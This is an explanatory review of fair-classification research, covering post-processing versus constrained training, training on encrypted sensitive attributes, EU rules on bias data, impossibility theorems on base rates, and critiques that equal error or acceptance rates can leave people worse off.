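They blame two flaws for earlier results that seemed to favour more elaborate methods. Researchers had compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look fairer or more accurate because of its model rather than its fairness technique. These researchers had also required post-processing to make error rates exactly equal, while comparing it with methods that left some difference between them.

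To correct the first flaw, Cruz and Hardt take a classifier trained for fairness and choose the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This "unprocessing" recovers an unconstrained version of the model, which they can compare with others on equal terms. To correct the second, they use a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

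Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets with up to 2.3 million records. At every level of fairness, setting a separate threshold for each group on the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method, so constrained training sometimes helped produce better predictions. They suggest that the method's much longer computing time could be one reason.

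Cruz and Hardt did not test Zafar's covariance constraint, and they did not study demographic parity or data such as images and text. But one of their results counts against the constraint indirectly. On the two tasks they plotted in detail, no method based on logistic regression came close to the best models, which used gradient boosting, a technique that combines many small decision trees. Zafar's constraint works with linear and kernel classifiers, while group thresholds work with any model that produces a score. Post-processing also has a drawback, because making error rates exactly equal can require the classifier to decide some cases at random. In their example, allowing a gap of 5 points removes the need for this.

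Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found less consistent benefits. He applied one widely available post-processing tool to 21 combinations of model and dataset in eight evaluations, two of which used the same data. The tool narrowed the gap in acceptance rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it was initially above 20 points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it was initially below 5 points, though by at most 2.2 points. The gap in error rates, which Cruz and Hardt studied, narrowed in 15 of the 21 cases and widened in 6.

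Very small groups explain most of the failures with large initial gaps. Narla measured the difference between the highest and lowest groups, whatever their size, and the COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When he counted only groups with at least 30 people in the test data, the tool narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps. In the remaining case, the model had memorised its training data, and the tool had chosen its thresholds on that same data. The gap grew from 24 points to 36, but with thresholds chosen on separate data it fell to 1.

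Narla did not test any in-processing method, so his results cannot overturn Cruz and Hardt's ranking, but they do show what post-processing needs to work well. Cruz and Hardt chose their thresholds on separate data and kept only the four largest racial groups in their census data.

Equal rates can also hide worse treatment for everyone. In Narla's test on consumer loans, one model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers before post-processing. Afterward, it predicted default for about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of this increase may have come from optimizing the tool for balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight. Narla did not separate that effect from the effect of the fairness constraint.

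### Training on encrypted attributes

A company that needs people's race only for training may still have trouble getting it. People may not trust the company with the information, and a data breach could expose it. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018), which Gummadi co-wrote, proposes a way for a company to train with Zafar's covariance constraint without seeing anyone's sensitive attribute.

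The scheme also involves a regulator. Each person encodes their attribute as a number z, draws a random number r, and sends r to the regulator and z − r to the company. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so neither the company nor the regulator can learn anything about z from its number alone. The two then use a cryptographic protocol to compute with z without either learning it. At the end, only the company learns the model.

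The covariance constraint suits this arrangement because it is linear. The sensitive data enters only through

A = (1/N) Σ (z − z̄) x

which is a list with one number per feature, and the constraint becomes |Aθ| ≤ c. The two parties compute A once, under encryption, and reuse it throughout training. A constraint on error rates would need a new calculation at every step.

On a laptop, training took from 1 minute for 512 people to 111 minutes for about 65,000, excluding some preparatory computation. Checking a finished model took less than a second. Across six datasets, accuracy stayed within 4% of that achieved by Zafar's original optimiser. The hardest case was COMPAS, where Kilbertus and colleagues applied fairness constraints for seven sensitive attributes at once, one of them shared by only ten people in the training data. As they tightened these constraints, the classifier tended to predict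 the negative class for everyone.

The privacy guarantee holds only if the company and the regulator follow the protocol and don't pool their numbers. The regulator can also certify a model as fair, but the check covers only the covariance, so a certified model may still have very unequal acceptance rates. People also still have to supply their race or sex, even if nobody can read it.

### When no one has the attribute

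If people have not given their race or sex, a developer can try to guess it from names, addresses or other data. The harm depends on the kind of error. Suppose the guesses are wrong for a share e₁ of one group and e₀ of the other, and the errors have nothing to do with people's scores. Then:

covariance with guessed groups = (1 − e₁ − e₀) × true covariance

If race or sex is recorded wrongly for 20% of the people in each group, the measured covariance is 60% of the true one, so a limit of c on the measured covariance allows a true covariance of up to 1.67c. A limit of zero would still be correct in a large enough sample.

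Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. Suppose a developer guesses sex from hair length, and the data contains 50 long-haired women, 50 short-haired women and 100 short-haired men, whose average scores are 1, −1 and 2. Long-haired and short-haired people both average 1, so the developer finds zero covariance between guessed sex and score, even though women average 0 and men average 2. The developer can't discover the mistake without the missing data on people's actual sex.

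Another approach, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, needs no group labels. It trains the classifier to minimise the average loss among the people with the highest losses, say the top 20%. Any group that makes up at least 20% of the data then has an average loss no higher than the average for that top 20%. This protects large groups from very poor predictions, but it cannot equalise acceptance or error rates because it never compares groups. The people with the highest losses may also be those whose outcome labels are wrong.

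### The European rule on sensitive data

European data protection law sets extra conditions for using "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health but not sex. Kilbertus and colleagues explain that a company cannot rely on its "legitimate interests" to use such data for fair training and often needs people's explicit consent.

The EU has since made an exception for work on bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026 and now in force, amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The new *Article 4a* lets providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" process special categories of data as far as this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, with safeguards for people's rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among high-risk uses. The National Law Review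 reported that, while the law was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies urged legislators to keep the strict necessity test and define the scope clearly.

The article permits providers to use the data but does not require anyone to supply it. This suits the covariance constraint well, because a provider using it needs race only while training and checking the model. Group thresholds would require every applicant's race for as long as the system is in use, and a provider could find it harder to show that this is strictly necessary when another method doesn't require it.

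## Can fairness be written as a constraint?

A company's decisions could be unfair even if it has all the data it needs and its classifier meets the chosen fairness constraint exactly. This is because someone had to choose which rate to equalise, and equal rates may not be what the affected people need. Most critics who make this argument write about fair classification as a whole, and only some discuss the work of Zafar, Gummadi and colleagues.

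### Different base rates force a choice

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome occurs. Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
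| Others flagged | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 32% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but the tool flags more of group A, and its flags are less reliable in group B. To make the flags equally reliable while still catching 16 reoffenders in group B, the tool could wrongly flag only 4 people there, which would lower that group's false positive rate from 20% to 5%. To flag half of group B, it would have to flag at least 30 people who won't reoffend.

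Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the conflict in one formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates of reoffending, an imperfect tool can't have the same positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend), false positive rate and false negative rate for both. Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data had different base rates. That is how ProPublica could show that the tool's error rates were unequal, while the tool's developer showed from the same data that its flags were about equally reliable for both groups.

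Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They required calibration, which means that 30% of the people with a score of 30% belong to the positive class, in each group. They also required that people in the positive class have the same average score, y, in both groups, and that people in the negative class have the same average score, x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so:

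(1 − p)x + py = p

A base rate of 0.5 gives x = 1 − y, and a base rate of 0.2 gives x = (1 − y)/4. Both can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the conditions are relaxed slightly, the tool must still predict almost perfectly or the groups must have nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

Zafar and colleagues cite both results in their 2019 article. They accept that no classifier can meet all their measures when base rates differ, but think it is still worth looking for the best compromise. However, they also list as an advantage that their method lets a designer constrain acceptance rates and error rates together. Equalising both exactly when base rates differ would mean accepting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

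The designer therefore has to make a value judgement before the optimisation starts. The team's advice to consider whether past decisions are reliable helps with part of that judgement, but it doesn't settle whether equal false positive rates matter more than equally reliable flags.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) treat the conflict as less of a problem. They argue that the theorems mainly show that flawed criteria are incompatible with one another, and that a good decision rule would usually violate those criteria anyway.

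### Equal rates can leave people worse off

A longer version of that paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), illustrates the objection with diabetes screening. Medical researchers have suggested testing anyone with at least a 1.5% risk of the disease. In a sample of about 15,000 US adults, doctors following that rule would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, because diabetes is more common among Asian Americans. To test 75% of each group, doctors could raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would get an unnecessary one. Nobody would benefit, because there is no shortage of tests.

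The measure that Zafar and colleagues recommend when the correct decision can be established, as a blood test can do for diabetes, has the same problem. They recommend equal acceptance rates only when the correct decision is hard to establish. Under the 1.5% rule, doctors would test 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it, and equalising those rates would also require different thresholds for the two groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, for almost all combinations of risk distributions, the policy that is best for each patient violates both measures.

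The 2018 paper made the same argument about bail. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If the best policy were to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk, equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, as its discussion shows.) Courts would detain some white defendants unnecessarily and release some high-risk black defendants, whose victims would often be black too.

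Equal error rates can also come from worse predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk scores of black defendants, and false positive rates became equal only when those scores were barely better than chance.

These examples assume that the risk estimates are accurate and that a mistake does everyone the same harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detention might do more harm to black defendants, which could justify a higher threshold for them. They cite Zafar's papers only as examples of work on these measures, so they object to the goal of equal rates rather than to the covariance constraint in particular.

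Zafar's own experiments provide more direct evidence. On the bank marketing data, the classifier predicts which customers will take out a term deposit. Without constraints, it predicted that 6% of customers aged 25 to 60 would do so, compared with 25% of younger and older customers. The constraint narrowed the gap only by lowering the rate for younger and older customers, because that reduced accuracy the least. On the Adult income data, by contrast, the constrained classifier predicted high incomes for more women and fewer men.

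Zafar and colleagues considered the bank result a problem mainly for the business, which might lose existing customers. Their finer version, which protects chosen people from rejection, accepted more people in both age groups but was less accurate when the remaining gap between the groups was the same.

Constraints on error rates can have a similar effect. In one of the team's tests on artificial data, an unconstrained classifier was 81% accurate and wrongly accepted 30% of one group's negative cases and 7% of the other's. When the researchers constrained both kinds of error, the error rates were nearly equal because the classifier accepted almost everyone. It wrongly accepted 80% and 85% of the two groups' negative cases, respectively, and its accuracy fell to 58%.

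Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, studied Zafar's covariance constraint using a linear support vector machine. They assumed that people benefit from being accepted, and measured a group's welfare by its acceptance rate. They proved that, as long as the constraint affects the solution, making its limit slightly stricter can increase the classifier's loss without changing any decisions, because the weights change too little to move anyone across the decision boundary.

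A larger change in the limit does move people across the boundary, and it can move them in either direction. Hu and Chen proved that a stricter limit can therefore lower both groups' acceptance rates, and they found examples on the Adult data. Always preferring the stricter limit thus violates the Pareto principle, which rules out choosing an option when another is better for everyone.

This doesn't mean a constrained classifier is always worse than an unconstrained one. A designer who tries several limits, as Zafar and colleagues advise, can compare both groups' acceptance rates and discard any classifier that is worse for everyone. Acceptance is also a crude measure of welfare, since a loan can harm someone who can't repay it. Hu and Chen also acknowledge that some people value equality itself, even if it lowers total welfare.

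Their analysis also implies that an unconstrained classifier isn't neutral. They proved that any classifier makes the decisions a social planner would make under some set of weights on different people's welfare. A classifier trained without a fairness constraint therefore still gives some people's interests more weight than others', usually without anyone having chosen those weights.

### What happens around the classifier

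In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that fairness belongs to the whole system of people and rules around an algorithm, so adjusting the algorithm alone can't secure it. They described five common mistakes, or "traps". One of these, the "framing trap", is to model the algorithm but leave out what people do with its output.

Chouldechova showed how much it can matter what a classifier's output is used for. Suppose a court gives high-risk defendants sentences ten months longer than those it gives low-risk defendants. Among people who would not reoffend, two groups' average sentences then differ by ten months multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. On the COMPAS data, Zafar's constraint reduced that gap from 18 percentage points to 2, which would reduce the difference in average sentences from 1.8 months to about six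 days.

That benefit depends on judges following the scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some judges already discount women's risk scores, because the scores tend to overstate women's risk. If judges treat the same score differently for different people, equal error rates in the classifier don't guarantee equal error rates in court.

A group's false positive rate also depends on decisions made before the classifier runs. Suppose 100 people in a group would not reoffend, and a court detains 30 of them. Police then begin arresting people from this group for minor drug offences, adding 50 low-risk people who would not reoffend either, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls from 30% to 20%, although nobody is better off and 50 more people have been arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar case to argue that false positive rates are a poor measure of a group's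 wellbeing.

Another mistake Selbst identifies, the "portability trap", is reusing a tool in a setting where its output means something different. A high-risk label can lead to a longer sentence in one place and to extra support in another. The same constraint on false positives would equalise undeserved punishment in the first case and unneeded help in the second.

These criticisms are good reasons not to call a whole institution fair just because its classifier meets a fairness constraint. They are weaker reasons not to use a constraint, since a fairer score can still shorten some people's prison sentences. An institution could find some of the problems by measuring the fairness of its final decisions as well as the classifier's.

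### Labels and groups shaped by past injustice

The error-rate constraint treats the labels in the training data as correct. In crime data, the label usually records an arrest or a conviction. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences.

Suppose 40 of the 100 people in each of two groups will reoffend. Police catch 30 of the 40 in the first group, which they watch closely, and 20 of the 40 in the second. A perfect classifier would flag the 40 reoffenders in each group. But if arrests were used to measure reoffending, its false positive rate would be 10 in 70, or 14%, in the first group and 20 in 80, or 25%, in the second. Equalising these rates would mean wrongly flagging people in the first group or missing reoffenders in the second.

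Requiring equal acceptance rates would avoid this mistake, because acceptance rates don't depend on the labels. But the classifier would still use the same labels to learn which members of each group to accept. If past employers undervalued women with career breaks, a constrained classifier could accept more women overall and still reject those with career breaks.

Writing fairness as a constraint also requires choosing which groups to compare. A classifier that accepts only white women and black men can have equal acceptance rates by race and by sex while rejecting every black woman. Zafar and colleagues suggest a separate constraint for each combination of attributes, but this creates more small groups, and their method works less well for small groups.

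Fazelpour and Lipton's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* also questions the reasoning behind such constraints. Even if a just world would have equal hiring rates, imposing them in an unjust world may not be just, and the employer may not be the one who should correct the imbalance. That depends partly on who is responsible for the difference, which a constraint on hiring rates doesn't take into account.

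In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green contrasts "formal" fairness, which concerns a single decision, with "substantive" fairness, which also considers the social conditions behind the decision and its consequences. If oppression caused the difference in base rates, he would try to reduce that difference, or the harm that follows from a bad score, before choosing between incompatible measures of fairness. For bail, that could mean detaining fewer people before trial. Such changes could do more good than any constraint, but the person training the classifier usually cannot make them, and courts and banks still have to make decisions in the meantime.

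*Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) compares common fairness measures with theories of justice that look at people's resources, such as income. Anyone can check and compare these measures, so they are useful as a public standard, but they don't capture differences in what people can do with the same resources. For example, two people may receive equal loans, but one may have to spend much of the money on care for a disability. A measure that accounted for this would be harder to verify, which is a reasonable argument for using simple measures in law.

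### How Gummadi's own work changed

Gummadi and his colleagues looked beyond equal rates two years before they published their long article on fairness constraints. In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017), Zafar, Valera, Gummadi and others drew on economic research on dividing goods fairly to propose two conditions. Under "preferred treatment", no group would do better with another group's classifier. Under "preferred impact", every group does at least as well as it would under equal rates.

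If equal acceptance rates would mean accepting 10% of each group, for example, a classifier that accepts 15% of one and 20% of the other satisfies preferred impact. Gummadi's team trained classifiers under these conditions on artificial and real data, including COMPAS, and found them more accurate than classifiers with equal rates.

Preferred impact addresses the problem with the bank data, because it doesn't require rejecting younger and older customers when nobody else gains. However, it allows large gaps between groups, and its baseline is whatever the equal-rates classifier provides. Preferred treatment can require a different classifier for each group, so decisions would depend on race or sex.

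In a second line of work, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, including Gummadi, surveyed 576 members of the public about whether it is fair to use particular kinds of information to predict reoffending (*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2018). They also asked about eight properties of that information, such as its reliability, its relevance and whether the person being assessed chose it. A respondent's answers about these properties predicted with over 85% accuracy whether that respondent would call the use fair.

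The survey supports the criticism that equal rates capture only part of what people mean by fairness, since many of the respondents' concerns had nothing to do with differences between groups. But respondents often disagreed with one another, so a survey can't simply replace the designer's judgement. It also measures what people believe is fair, which may differ from what is fair.

Gummadi then worked on welfare with Hoda Heidari and others. Their 2018 paper, *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, takes its title from the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment of choosing rules for society without knowing one's own place in it. Hu and Chen describe the paper as proposing a measure of social welfare as the constraint during training. A 2019 paper by Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues linked common fairness measures to philosophical accounts of equality of opportunity. These accounts differ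 on which advantages people deserve and which are due to circumstances beyond their control, so choosing a measure means taking a position on that question.

In his later papers, Gummadi accepts much of the criticism of equal rates. The preference and welfare papers change what the classifier must satisfy, but they still write fairness as a condition on training.

### Constraints in recent research

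Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers increasingly recognised the weaknesses of formal definitions of fairness, but kept introducing new ones with similar problems. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have written one such definition into law by requiring pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give the old measures a new interpretation. They ask how much a classifier's overall acceptance rate changes when the mix of groups changes. If it accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other, and π is the second group's share of the population, the overall rate is:

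0.8(1 − π) + 0.4π = 0.8 − 0.4π

As π rises from 0 to 1, the overall acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40%. The largest possible change equals the gap between the groups' rates, so if a classifier accepts both groups at the same rate, the overall rate stays the same for any π. Taturyan and colleagues use this to train classifiers under constraints that hold for any mix of the two groups. This is useful when a company uses a model in a new region, but it assumes that the people within each group stay the same. It also doesn't establish whether the acceptance rate is the right thing to keep stable.

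*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) offers a common mathematical framework for describing fairness measures, including a way to combine several into one weighted score. Such a score can make a compromise between incompatible measures explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights.
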